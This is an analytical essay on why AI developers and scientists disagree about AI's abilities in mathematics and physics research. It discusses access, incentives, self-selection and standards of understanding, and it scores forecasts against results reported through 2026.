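Early access to models is a good explanation for disagreements about what AI can already do. In February 2026, a mathematician and a Google DeepMind researcher could have disagreed about whether AI could prove research-level lemmas even if both accurately described what they had seen. Much of that disagreement would have disappeared by October, when anyone could pay for a model that solved seven of First Proof's ten problems.

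Early access to models is a much weaker explanation for disagreements about the distant future. If developers are four months ahead and everyone expects the same rate of progress, their forecasts should differ by about four months. Company leaders and the median LEAP expert differed by more than a decade on when artificial general intelligence would arrive. When Jared Kaplan gave his June 2024 talk about AI surpassing theoretical physicists by 2030, no internal model could have shown him anything close to that.

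Access could have a larger effect if it changes how fast people think AI is improving. Someone at OpenAI sees a series of unfinished models, each better than the last, and can extrapolate from the trend. A professor may try a chatbot once, find a mistake and not return for a year, and so have only one result to judge by. But the professor could find the trend in published results, without access to internal models.

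People who use the same model also disagree. Raju's team saw Astra solve 49 of the team's 50 problems and still thought that human experts had to set the direction of research. They were judging a different ability from the one people at OpenAI were judging. The choice of test can also lead to disagreement. *OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collects 82 unresolved problems from mathematics and theoretical physics, and Astra solved an average of 14 percent of them. Someone could honestly cite Raju's benchmark to support high expectations of Astra, or *OpenProblemBench* to support low ones.

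By autumn 2026 many leading physicists had access to the best public models. Edward Witten, the most-cited living theorist, was crediting Claude Opus in his papers, according to Kagan-Kans. A forecaster could test the access explanation by surveying physicists and developers just before a major model release and again two months later. If the gap stayed the same, access would not be the main cause.

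### What companies and scientists have to gain

AI companies benefit from high expectations of their products, which attract investors, customers and employees, and proving a famous theorem is good publicity. The people announcing results may be sincere, but a company has more reason to look for successes than for failures, and can choose which to publish.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) warns policymakers that the technology industry has a strong commercial incentive to overstate what its products can do. A working group of 16 people, most of them mathematicians, wrote it after a conference at Leiden University and published it on 2 June. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. The declaration also objects to companies announcing results on "market timelines" in press releases and blog posts,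 often without a paper that other mathematicians can evaluate. It argues that these announcements tend to exaggerate AI's part and leave out the earlier human work behind the result. *Mathematicians warn about the dangers of AI in a declaration*, an article in Eindhoven University of Technology's news site Cursor, reports the concern that exaggeration creates misplaced confidence in AI's current abilities.

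An episode from October 2025 illustrates the concern raised in the Declaration. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that lists problems posed by Paul Erdős. Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrote on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others. Bloom called this a "dramatic misrepresentation". He listed a problem as open if he personally didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found existing papers that contained the solutions.

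Weil deleted his post. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, one of OpenAI's main rivals, called the episode embarrassing. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had also publicized the results, acknowledged that the model had only found existing solutions, but pointed out that searching the literature is hard. This was a fair point, since mathematicians now use AI for literature searches more than for anything else. But OpenAI's staff had announced something much more impressive, that the model had solved unsolved problems, without checking with the person who ran the list.

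The episode is a good reason to check such announcements, but it is weak evidence about whether the next one is true. Seven months later OpenAI announced that an internal model had refuted Erdős's distance conjecture. The company had at least as much to gain as before, but this time its claim was correct. Bloom and other mathematicians wrote a paper discussing the refutation.

OpenAI's release of results on 372 problems on 6 October 2026 gives a larger sample. OpenAI said it had solved 63 percent of the problems completely and another 27 percent in special cases. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined the release four days later. By then, three proofs had been withdrawn and 14 had needed repairs, together less than 5 percent of the total. OpenAI had a strong incentive to exaggerate, but the mathematics was mostly sound, though more errors could have emerged later.

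Leech and colleagues also found signs that a company can give a misleading impression without making a false claim. OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, so its success rate was roughly 9 percent, compared with 45 percent in an earlier announcement. A reader who saw only a list of solved problems could not have worked out the success rate. OpenAI also published its prompts for only ten of the proofs.

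### Scientists' own interests

Scientists also have some interests that favour low expectations of AI. A mathematician's standing depends on being able to do what few others can, and a department's funding depends on politicians believing the department needs people. Understanding AI mentions a White House report that argued for moving resources away from "legacy" research institutions and used AI in mathematics as a case study. Scientists who fear for their departments have a reason to emphasize what AI can't do.

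Other interests push scientists the opposite way. According to Kagan-Kans, OpenAI gives Andreas Karch an expensive ChatGPT subscription for free and likes to see physicists using its models. The Leiden Declaration acknowledges that companies have offered mathematicians lucrative jobs, money and computing power while universities are short of funds. Some scientists hold posts in both academia and industry, such as Venkatesa Chandrasekaran at Stanford and OpenAI. First Proof accepts unrestricted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic, but does not use them to pay its board.

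These benefits make it hard to tell whether self-interest or access explains a scientist's optimism. Karch's subscription might make him feel more kindly towards OpenAI, but it also lets him run a leading model around the clock, so he knows much better than most physicists what it can do.

Two of the Declaration's authors, Johannes Schmitt and David Holmes, helped to build ProofCouncil, which solved nine of First Proof's ten problems in October. They know how capable AI is and can still object to how companies advertise it, so the Declaration is not simply the work of sceptics protecting their profession. But it also asks mathematicians to consider whether non-proprietary or small-scale systems would be enough for their work. A mathematician who chose an open-weight model on principle might have tried Kimi K3, the model behind Humanize, which solved none of the ten problems. Its reviewers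 found it generally less capable than the leading model of December 2025. Distrust of companies can therefore lower mathematicians' expectations by keeping them away from the best models.

### Why a motive doesn't show that a belief is false

If someone has a motive to say something whether or not it is true, their statement is weaker evidence, but it isn't evidence for the opposite. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30 percent chance that AI will write a first-rate physics paper unaided within a year, and then hears an executive predict that it will. Because the executive has a motive, the forecaster should raise that estimate less than they would for a disinterested speaker, but the motive is no reason to lower it below 30 percent.

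- If the executive was 90 percent likely to make this prediction whether or not it was going to come true, the forecaster has learned nothing and should stay at 30 percent.
- If the executive was 90 percent likely to make it when it was going to come true and 45 percent likely otherwise, the odds double from 3:7 to 6:7, and the forecaster should move to about 46 percent.

The forecaster should go below 30 percent only if the executive was less likely to make the prediction when it was true than when it was false, and self-interest is no reason to expect that. Likewise, a professor's doubts deserve less weight if the professor's job depends on AI being bad at physics, but they don't become evidence that AI is good at physics.

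Statements against the speaker's interests are more informative. Netrapalli works for Google DeepMind, but OpenAI's model came first and Google's third on the benchmark he coordinated. Noam Brown of OpenAI had little to gain from saying that Astra was not building new branches of mathematics.

If self-interest were the main cause of the gap, the gap should shrink when people answer privately and have a reason to be accurate. The LEAP panel pays prizes for accuracy, and its industry members answered much like everyone else. This fits the idea that self-interest affects what company leaders say in public more than what their employees believe. But few panel members came from the leading companies, and no chief executive's private forecast is available.

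### Self-selection

Developers could also be more optimistic because optimists are more likely to become developers. Someone who thinks AI will transform science within ten years has a good reason to work on it, while a physicist who expects little from it would rather stay in physics. Kaplan, for example, left physics because he expected AI to progress quickly.

An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 200 of 1,000 theorists expect fast progress in AI and the other 800 do not. Ten percent of the first group and 1 percent of the second leave to join AI laboratories.

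| | Expect fast progress | Do not | Share who expect fast progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone moves | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Join laboratories | 20 | 8 | 71% |
| Stay in physics | 180 | 792 | about 19% |

A pollster who compared the two groups afterwards would find a gap of 53 percentage points, even though nobody had changed their mind, seen a secret model or said anything they didn't believe.

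The size of the gap depends mainly on how much more likely optimists are to join. Before anyone joins, the odds that a theorist is an optimist are 1 to 4. Optimists are ten times as likely to join, so the odds among joiners are 10 to 4, which means 71 percent of them are optimists. If optimists were only three times as likely to join, the odds would be 3 to 4, and 43 percent of joiners would be optimists. That would still be more than twice the share among those who stayed.

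Self-selection hardly changes the group that stays behind. In the example, only 28 of the 1,000 theorists left, so the share of optimists in physics fell by about one and a half percentage points. Self-selection can explain why AI laboratories have so many optimists, but not why most physicists have low expectations to begin with. It also doesn't show who is right, because the 200 optimists might have understood AI better than their colleagues, or their optimism might have come from something else, such as a liking for science fiction.

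### Jacob Tsimerman's move to OpenAI

Tsimerman is an example of a scientist who expected rapid progress before he joined an AI laboratory. He announced the move on 23 July 2026, at a press conference just after receiving his Fields Medal. Cohen (2026), in *The Math Superstar Who’s Terrified of AI*, reports that Tsimerman was taking leave from the University of Toronto. Tsimerman had already written a paper classifying the ways AI might kill everyone, and had stopped accepting graduate students who weren't engaging with AI, because he couldn't be sure mathematics had a future.

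He had stated his expectations publicly before he moved. According to *新晋菲尔兹奖得主，当天宣布加入OpenAI* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, he argued in his only post on X that solving problems makes up nearly all of mathematical research. If someone proved the Zilber–Pink conjecture in its general form, he wrote, his main research area would disappear and everyone in it would have to find new problems. In an interview earlier in 2026, he had spoken of the timescale for AI's advance in proving theorems as two years rather than five.

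All this fits self-selection well, because Tsimerman already thought AI would soon be better than mathematicians and OpenAI did not need to persuade him. He told Nichols (2026), in *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*, that AI safety is the most important issue of our time and that a machine learning laboratory is the best place to work on it. People who fear fast progress and people who are excited by it can therefore both have good reasons to join a laboratory, and both raise the average forecast inside the company.

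Tsimerman's move can also be read as a sign that he had learned something most mathematicians had not. He had shifted his attention from number theory towards AI, so he had probably examined the evidence more closely than most of his colleagues. 量子位 also reports that one of his students, who works at Anthropic, had used Claude to find the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture three days before the ceremony. If so, his forecast was well informed, and other mathematicians should perhaps pay attention to it.

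Ernest Ryu's career fits this second reading even better. He joined OpenAI a few months after ChatGPT helped him settle his 1983 question. His experience with the model may well have changed his mind about it, but he may also have tried it because he already expected it to work.

The invented example fits each of these readings. If the 200 optimists were the theorists who had happened to test a strong model on their own research, optimists would still make up 71 percent of the joiners and about 19 percent of the rest, but the joiners' optimism would be based on better evidence.

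But differences in information can't be the whole explanation. Yu Deng won a Fields Medal at the same ceremony, had heard about the same results, and expected AI to help mathematicians rather than replace them. The two men disagreed about how far the trend would continue, and neither had yet worked at a company with internal models.

Regular surveys of scientists that recorded who later joined an AI company could separate the explanations. If self-selection is the main cause, future joiners should already expect more of AI than their colleagues do, and their forecasts should stay about the same after they move. If they learn from internal models, their forecasts should rise after they arrive. If they learned from their own experiments with AI, the rise should come before the move. The surveys should also include scientists who turned down an offer, to show whether companies favor optimists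 when hiring or optimists are more likely to choose to join.

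## Do the two groups mean the same thing by a new result?

The two groups often mean different things by a new result. An AI company usually announces one when its model has solved a problem and someone has checked the answer. Many mathematicians think a result has little value until people understand it, and many physicists first ask whether they can learn anything about nature from it. So two people can disagree about whether an AI advanced the field even when they agree about everything it did.

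Different standards for what counts as a new result account for some of the gap between what scientists and developers say in interviews. They should matter much less when both groups forecast a specific event, such as a proof of a named conjecture by 2030, because the question defines most of what counts.

Avigad describes a case in which a company and a group of mathematicians had different ideas of when a job was done. Maryna Viazovska won a Fields Medal for proving which arrangement of equal spheres is densest in eight-dimensional space. In early 2024 she and a student, Sidharth Hariharan, began a project to write her proof in Lean, and volunteers later joined them. In early 2026 the startup Math Inc. finished the formal proof with its AI agent, Gauss, after working on it in secret.

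Nobody had doubted the theorem, so Avigad considers the formal proof on its own "close to worthless". The team had wanted to understand the argument better and build a library that other projects could use. AI-written proofs tend to be long and specific to the task at hand, and the team feared that nobody would improve the code once Math Inc. had declared the project finished. The company agreed to share the credit and help revise the code.

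### Thurston's case for understanding

The Fields Medal-winning geometer William Thurston gave the best-known argument for the team's view in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. He preferred to begin by asking how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, and thought it was a mistake to begin with how they prove theorems. He regarded proofs as one of several ways to advance that understanding.

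One of Thurston's examples was the controversy over the four-colour theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved with a computer's help in 1976. He thought the controversy had little to do with doubts that the theorem was true. Mathematicians also wanted a proof a person could understand.

His other main example was his own career. In the 1970s he proved a series of theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers like the pages of a book. Within a few years most people had left the subject, and some advisers were warning students to avoid it because Thurston was solving all its problems. He thought plenty of good questions remained. People left, in his view, because his papers assumed ideas that few readers shared, and newcomers saw little chance of proving anything before he did. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he spent much more time explaining how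 he thought and building the background others would need. Many people joined in, and they proved theorems that he had not.

This is one mathematician's account of his own work, and the two subjects may have differed in other ways. Still, Thurston's experience with foliations is a close precedent for the alarm that OpenAI's papers caused in October 2026. His theorems were correct and important, but he thought the way he had produced them helped drive mathematicians out of the field.

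Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, explain how understanding a proof helps the reader in practice. They compare an experienced mathematician's first impression of a proof to a smell. A proof smells good partly because it contains a story about why the theorem is true, an idea they credit to Thurston. The reader can see which steps matter most to the argument, which are new and which are routine. This makes it easier to guess whether the argument would work in other settings and whether a small error would be easy to repair.

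In the past, anyone who wrote a correct proof of a hard theorem almost certainly understood it. Klowden and Tao point out that this no longer holds with AI, since a model can produce a valid proof without going through the reasoning that a person would need to discover it. Checking the proof with a proof assistant can give mathematicians a reason to trust the theorem without that reasoning, but it doesn't show them what else the argument might be useful for.

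Klowden studies art, and both authors use AI tools in their research. They see AI as a natural continuation of earlier tools and want people to develop it in ways that expand human thought.

### The Fields medallists' statement

On 11 September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Three days earlier, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The medallists accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected that companies were treating solutions as the goal rather than as a measurable stand-in for understanding.

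According to Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, the medallists want mathematics to advance mathematicians' "conceptual understanding and insight". They think the "mass production" of proofs by AI endangers this culture. Tao had been publicly optimistic about AI for years and had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months before. A forecaster would be wrong to count the 25 signatures as doubts about AI's ability.

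Solving a famous problem used to be a good sign of progress because it usually took new ideas that other people could use. It would no longer be a good sign if AI solutions contained no such ideas, or if nobody could extract them. The evidence so far is mixed. Mathematicians reused the main technique of the AI proof about Erdős's distance conjecture within a week, but extracting ideas from other AI proofs has taken much more effort.

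OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is an example. The conjecture states that even when 99 percent of the equations in a system of simple equations can hold at once, finding values that satisfy just 1 percent of them is as hard as a large family of notoriously difficult computing problems. Dana Moshkovitz of the University of Texas at Austin had worked on it since about 2009. In a post on Planet Musings (2026), which collects posts from scientists' blogs, her husband Scott Aaronson describes how she spent nearly all her time for several weeks trying to understand the proof. She worked with other experts, including Subhash Khot, who had posed the conjecture, and with GPT-6 Astra.

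By the end of October she could explain the proof's main innovation, a new way of encoding information, in a two-hour talk. She had also found a couple of other ideas in it that were interesting on their own. So the proof contained new ideas, but several leading specialists needed weeks to extract them. OpenAI's release covered 372 problems, and at three weeks each, one expert would need more than 20 years to work through them all, although many are probably easier to understand.

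### Litt's library

Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt is much less worried about a world in which AI has proved everything. According to Scientific American, he wrote an essay in February 2026 that imagines a library, stocked by superintelligent AI, containing every possible proof. A mathematician could read any of the books but could never write a new one.

Litt thinks mathematicians who found such a library "would be unbelievably excited, and immediately get to work" exploring the shelves and digesting the proofs. He says his own job "wouldn't even change at all", because it already consists of trying to understand things. This is Thurston's view taken to its limit, where mathematics continues even though people prove nothing new.

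But an AI able to write all the books could also act as the librarian, pointing to the most interesting proofs, explaining them at whatever level a reader wanted and noticing connections between them. People would still enjoy learning, much as students do now, but the profession would have a harder time explaining why anyone should pay for it. Avigad's colleagues often remind him that professional chess players have survived computers that play far better than they do. He finds this "small comfort", since schools don't make every child study chess.

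Many respondents to the MIT students' survey wouldn't want the job either, though they and Litt could agree exactly on what AI will be able to do.

### Did mathematicians move the standard?

Developers can fairly be suspicious of this emphasis on understanding, because understanding is hard to measure and mathematicians have talked about it far more since AI began proving important theorems. At the July congress, Jacob Tsimerman made a similar complaint about shifting claims.

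Klowden and Tao acknowledge that this has happened before. People considered chess a good measure of intelligence, but largely stopped doing so after computers beat the masters by mechanically searching through moves. For now, Klowden and Tao suggest testing whether an AI can coherently explain and defend how it arrived at a proof. They ask whether people would "have to move the goalposts once again" if future models passed this test.

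The standard of understanding is much older than AI's run of famous results, which began in May 2026, so mathematicians did not invent it to protect themselves from AI. In 1979 the computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which people read it, criticize it, generalize it and use it. They were arguing against a movement to prove computer programs correct and had no reason to protect mathematicians from AI. Thurston wrote in 1994, when computers were still a minor aid to most mathematicians.

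In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) apply the same standard they used in their 1979 argument to OpenAI's October papers, which they call "industrial pollution". They argue that people's attention is limited and that a flood of unexamined papers makes the good ones harder to find.

The charge is fairer when it concerns what individual mathematicians chose to emphasize. When Martin Hairer offered reassurance in February 2026 that mathematics was safe, for example, he relied on a claim about AI's ability that later results weakened. The profession also rewarded proofs long before AI could write them. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered million-dollar prizes for solving problems, and Thurston himself complained in 1994 that mathematicians gave each other credit mainly for theorems. Developers who chose famous problems as targets were using the profession's own rewards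 as a guide to what it valued.

Part of the confusion comes from using "understanding" for two standards. Some people ask whether the AI understands what it has proved, and the tests for that have changed repeatedly as models passed them. Thurston's standard, which has stayed the same, was whether people understand. Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist, said when he endorsed the Leiden Declaration in June, "The goal of mathematical research is human understanding of mathematics." He is quoted in *Notes on Wick Rotation and Chiral Field Theories*, a page on Columbia University mathematician Peter Woit's blog. No AI could meet this standard by itself, however capable, so falling short of it is no evidence that a model is weak.

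### The case for facing the theorems

Avigad cares about understanding too, but he worries that mathematicians will use it as a refuge. He wrote in March 2026 that "we are running out of places to hide" and that AI would soon prove theorems better than people can. Mathematicians have also been proud of their insight and their ability to spot analogies and make far-reaching generalizations, and he thought AI was moving toward those abilities as well. He wants mathematicians to help shape the technology, and he asks whether it would be so bad if AI helped to prove Goldbach's conjecture or settle whether P equals NP.

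An announcement in early December supports his point about insight. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic reported solutions to a long list of major problems in number theory, and wrote that the key thing "searched for and eventually found was the right definition". Choosing definitions is a large part of building a theory, and many sceptics had expected theory-building to remain a human task. But Woit (2026) writes in *The Singularity* that he could not find any form of the definition in the announcement. Without it, mathematicians who want to use the new concept lack the most valuable part of the result. Woit also complains that most of what AI produces in mathematics is Lean code that people can't read.

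Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, is harsher about the objectors. The Association for Human Mathematics, a new group, condemned OpenAI's October release and stated that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson imagines the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy saying this to Srinivasa Ramanujan, who was self-taught and had sent him pages of strange new formulas. On this view, a true and interesting theorem is welcome whether or not anyone asked for it.

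He still wants human understanding to be central to mathematics. He expects that mathematicians would find new uses for the ideas in OpenAI's papers, some practical, if they understood them. He adds that this reason won't persuade anyone who is happy to let AI understand and apply the ideas as well.

The most important disagreement here is probably about the value of understanding. Someone who values it because it leads to further discoveries should care less about it if AI can make those discoveries alone, and whether it can is a question of fact. But people who value understanding for its own sake have no reason to change their minds, whatever AI achieves.

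In physics, one scientist named a standard in advance and then kept to it. In June 2026 Anastasia Volovich told a conference that a particular nine-loop calculation, a very precise one in quantum field theory, should be a benchmark for any "AI takeover". Matt von Hippel, a former physicist who writes the 4gravitons blog, repeated the challenge and promised to take notice if AI solved such problems in his old field. Anthropic's staff read the post and had Claude do the calculation for about $1,000.

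He did take notice, calling the result a significant next step in an ongoing research programme. He also wrote that the calculation followed a known recipe and revealed little about whether AI could make field-defining breakthroughs. His challenge had never included such breakthroughs, so he was limiting his conclusion rather than adding a condition. He disclosed that Anthropic paid him to write about the result for its website.

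### A proof that quantum field theories exist

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a rigorous proof that certain quantum field theories exist. One of these is quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong force that holds quarks together inside protons. The proof's reception shows that physicists can agree on much about a result and still value it very differently.

A quantum field theory describes particles as ripples in fields that fill space. Because the particles interact, physicists can rarely solve the equations exactly. They often start with particles that don't interact and add a series of corrections, or divide space and time into a grid and simulate the theory on a computer. Both methods give approximate answers and have worked extremely well.

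Mathematicians want to know what these answers approximate. When people calculate more digits of pi, they can prove that the digits approach a definite number. The equivalent for a physicist's grid is to prove that, as the squares shrink, the answers approach those of one exact theory. That theory must also obey the rules that physicists expect, including Einstein's relativity, and its particles must still interact. Mathematical physicists had proved this for simpler theories, but not for Yang–Mills theory, the kind that describes the strong force, in the four dimensions of space and time.

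OpenAI announced only the existence proof, which is the first of two parts of a Millennium Prize Problem. The second part is to prove that gluons, the particles that carry the strong force, always clump together into objects with mass, even though gluons have no mass in the equations. Mathematicians wanted the first part mainly because nobody can prove the second about a theory that lacks an exact definition.

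Physicists already had good evidence for the theory from experiments and simulations. Matt Strassler, a physicist at Harvard, wrote in a post carried by Planet Musings that for most experts the existence proof was worth "a raised eyebrow", while a proof of the second part would deserve a "WOW!" He thought the existence proof was important but wouldn't affect most physicists' research. It was also hundreds of pages long and very hard to read, so he expected experts to need weeks or months to find out whether it had any use in physics.

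David Gross took the result more seriously. He won a Nobel Prize for discovering that the strong force weakens at very short distances, so physicists would listen to his opinion. OpenAI approached him before publishing the proof, and he put together the committee of five physicists that reviewed it. On 3 November Douglas and colleagues reported that they were comparing the definitions in the Lean code with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. They held back the proof meanwhile, which annoyed many people who wanted to study it immediately.

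The committee concluded on 25 November that OpenAI's proof passed its tests for Yang–Mills theory but didn't properly credit the earlier work on which the construction rests. Douglas and colleagues wrote that a computer settles whether a formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The committee released OpenAI's remaining material the same day, marked as unassessed. It also described the episode as "remarkable developments".

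Woit was far more critical, dismissing the announcement on his blog as slop and a publicity stunt. In a passage that theHigherGeometer posted without naming its writer, a critic objected to OpenAI's further claim to have constructed "a unified completion of the Standard Model", the theory that covers all known particles and every force except gravity. The critic says the construction has no Higgs field, which gives many particles their mass, and no mechanism to split one unified force into the separate forces that physicists observe. If that is right, OpenAI may have proved a correct theorem and given it the wrong name, because the theory would be interesting but would not describe known particles.

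Woit objects to how the company described its result and to the idea that the result matters much for physics, but he doesn't have a low opinion of AI's mathematical ability. In December he wrote that pure mathematics had reached "the Singularity", the long-predicted point at which AI transforms everything, and that he hoped to finish a paper before it hit fundamental physics.

4gravitons argues that physicists who are indifferent to the proof are relying on an outdated habit. Physicists have usually ignored rigorous mathematics because it was so slow that they had moved on by the time mathematicians made an idea precise. AI has made mathematics fast. Once a physical theory has an exact definition in Lean, developers can also train models on it, because a computer can check every answer. The next test would be the second part of the Millennium Prize Problem. If AI can't solve that, 4gravitons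 expects it to do little else with the new definitions.

Strassler and von Hippel largely agree about what OpenAI proved. One was judging its value to a physicist today, while the other was guessing what AI might do with it later, so both could be right.

### What would count as solving quantum gravity?

The committee could test OpenAI's proof because physicists and mathematicians broadly agreed on what a Yang–Mills theory is. They have no such agreement about quantum gravity, and the experiments that could settle the matter are far from feasible.

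Physicists also disagree about whether the existing theories do what their supporters claim. According to 4gravitons, string theorists believe the different versions of their theory are parts of one unique theory, but critics doubt that this unique theory exists. Supporters of loop quantum gravity think it can describe a world like ours, while opponents think it leaves space and time crumpled into nonsense. A third approach, asymptotic safety, depends on gravity having a special mathematical property, and critics think the evidence for this property is too weak.

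AI might settle some of these arguments if someone defined the theories exactly, for example by proving that one of them contradicts itself. That would be real progress, but several theories might remain, and physicists would have to choose between their drawbacks. One might need extra dimensions, and another might violate a principle that many physicists consider essential. Von Hippel therefore describes quantum gravity as "a question of which bullets you're willing to bite", and doubts that technical skill alone can answer it.

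*Notes on Wick Rotation and Chiral Field Theories* describes a 2026 conversation between Brian Greene and Leonard Susskind, one of the founders of string theory. Susskind accepts that the precisely defined versions of the theory don't match the real world, and hopes that some unknown variant will. When Greene asked what would convince him to put the theory away, he replied, "I don't know the answer to that." If leading theorists can't say what would count against their theory, they will struggle to agree that an AI has replaced it with a better one.

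A prediction that AI will "solve quantum gravity by 2030" is therefore nearly impossible to score. A forecaster could ask instead whether AI will prove that a named theory is inconsistent, or whether most physicists in a survey will accept an AI's theory. The survey would settle the second question, though its result would depend on persuasion as well as truth.

### Fact, definition or value

Evidence can settle a dispute about fact, and agreeing on what a word means settles a dispute about definition. A dispute about value can continue after people agree on the facts and definitions. The table shows which kind of dispute remains for each of the five claims about AI in research.

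| Claim | Remaining dispute | What people disagree about |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up routine research | Fact | How much time people save once they have checked the AI's work |
| AI solves well-posed research problems | Definition | Whether a solution counts if an expert helped or if nobody understands it |
| AI solves famous open problems | Value in mathematics, definition in physics | Whether solving them is the goal, and whether a proof about an established theory counts as new physics |
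| AI chooses problems and builds theories | Fact, and also definition in quantum gravity | Whether AI can do this reliably without people, and what would count as a successful theory |
| AI replaces most researchers | Fact and value | How many researchers universities will employ, which depends partly on how much people will pay for human understanding |

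## Whose expectations came closer to what happened?

In mathematics, the leaders of AI companies came closer than most scientists to predicting what AI had done by December 2026. They often got the dates wrong, and some of their boldest predictions failed, but nearly everyone else expected too little. Few other AI developers have published dated forecasts, so their accuracy is hard to judge. In physics, the most important forecasts have deadlines in 2027 or later.

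### How to score a forecast

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures a forecast's error as the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If an event happens, someone who gave it a 10 percent chance scores (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81, and someone who gave it a 50 percent chance scores (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25. If it doesn't happen, the first person scores 0.01 and the second scores 0.25.

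Lower Brier scores are better. Always saying 50 percent earns a score of 0.25, so a forecaster who averages more than that over many questions has done worse than someone who knew nothing. The score can only be calculated for forecasts that give a probability and have a clear outcome, which rules out most of what scientists and developers say in interviews.

### The main results

Most of the forecasts about AI and mathematics can be compared with five results.

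| Date | Result | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model |
| May 2026 | Disproof of Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points | Internal OpenAI model |
| July 2026 | Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture | Claude |
| 8 September 2026 | Solution of the Navier–Stokes problem | Internal OpenAI model |
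| 20 November 2026 | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Claude, working with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic |

Gemini scored 35 out of 42 at the olympiad, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026) dates the announcement about Erdős's conjecture to mid-May. The Navier–Stokes problem is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a proof that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The Clay Mathematics Institute's official statement of the problem allows such a force.

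People helped with both the last two results, which matters for forecasts about AI working alone. OpenAI's staff gave different versions of the problem to different groups of AI agents, moved agents from other problems when Navier–Stokes began to look promising, and used another AI system to pass useful ideas between the groups. Alpöge says he guided the search for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis from a simpler mathematical setting, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

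The Riemann hypothesis may also have been proved without AI. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, a Stanford mathematician released a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Williams reports that mathematicians were still working through it.

### Google DeepMind and the Clay Institute

Two statements from the first half of 2025 are a good test of the supposed gap because both concern the Millennium Prize Problems. In January, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of them, perhaps within "a year or year and a half". Later reports identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. In June, Martin Bridson, an Oxford mathematician and president of the Clay Institute, said in MIT Technology Review's *What's next for AI and math* (2025) that AI was still "very far away" from having anything serious to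 contribute to these problems.

Hassabis's period ended in July 2026. *Navier–Stokes Existence or Breakdown* (2026), notes on a lecture by Google DeepMind's partner Javier Gómez-Serrano, still described the problem as open in June. OpenAI's agents found their proof on 5 September. Hassabis picked the right problem and missed the date by about two months, but he named the wrong company. Bridson gave no date, but the proof came only 15 months after he spoke, which is hard to reconcile with "very far away".

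Neither man stated a probability, and who did better depends on the question. Suppose a reader had taken Hassabis to mean 70 percent and Bridson to mean 5 percent. These invented numbers would give the following scores:

| Question | Outcome | Hassabis (70%) | Bridson (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will Google DeepMind's team solve a prize problem by July 2026? | No | 0.49 | 0.0025 |
| Will any AI solve a prize problem by the end of 2026? | Yes | 0.09 | 0.90 |

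An investor choosing between AI companies would care about the first question, and Bridson's scepticism would have helped them. The Manifold prediction market *Serrano and Google DeepMind publish Navier-Stokes result by 2027?*, where traders at one point put the chance at 13 percent, would have helped too. The second question is more useful to someone who wants to know how good AI will be at mathematics, and Hassabis was much closer on that question.

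Bridson reasoned that olympiad problems follow patterns, which is why training camps can prepare teenagers for them. He said it was no great surprise that developers could train a machine to solve them too. Unsolved problems do mostly lack such patterns, but this was a poor guide to timing, as AI went from a gold medal to a Millennium Prize Problem in less than 14 months.

OpenAI's researchers hadn't expected their model to solve the Navier-Stokes problem either. They had been training it only since 28 August. On 1 September they heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems, and they set the model to work on all six that remained. "We didn't expect it to solve any," Noam Brown of OpenAI said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). They had a proof for Navier-Stokes about 88 hours after the first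 agents started.

The rumour concerned a result by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. On 15 August they had shown with AI's help that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, can break down. According to Scientific American, they were following an approach by two other mathematicians, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster had taken up that approach about a year earlier, so at least one working scientist had thought the neighbouring problem was worth a year of attempts with AI.

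### Other scientists' expectations

Other mathematicians had expectations similar to Bridson's. In the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's article *OK Google, Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, from before the 2025 olympiad, Kevin Buzzard gave "proving the Riemann hypothesis in 2026" as an example of hype. The hypothesis was proved that year. Not long before the proof, Terence Tao speculated that an AI-assisted one might come in 2050.

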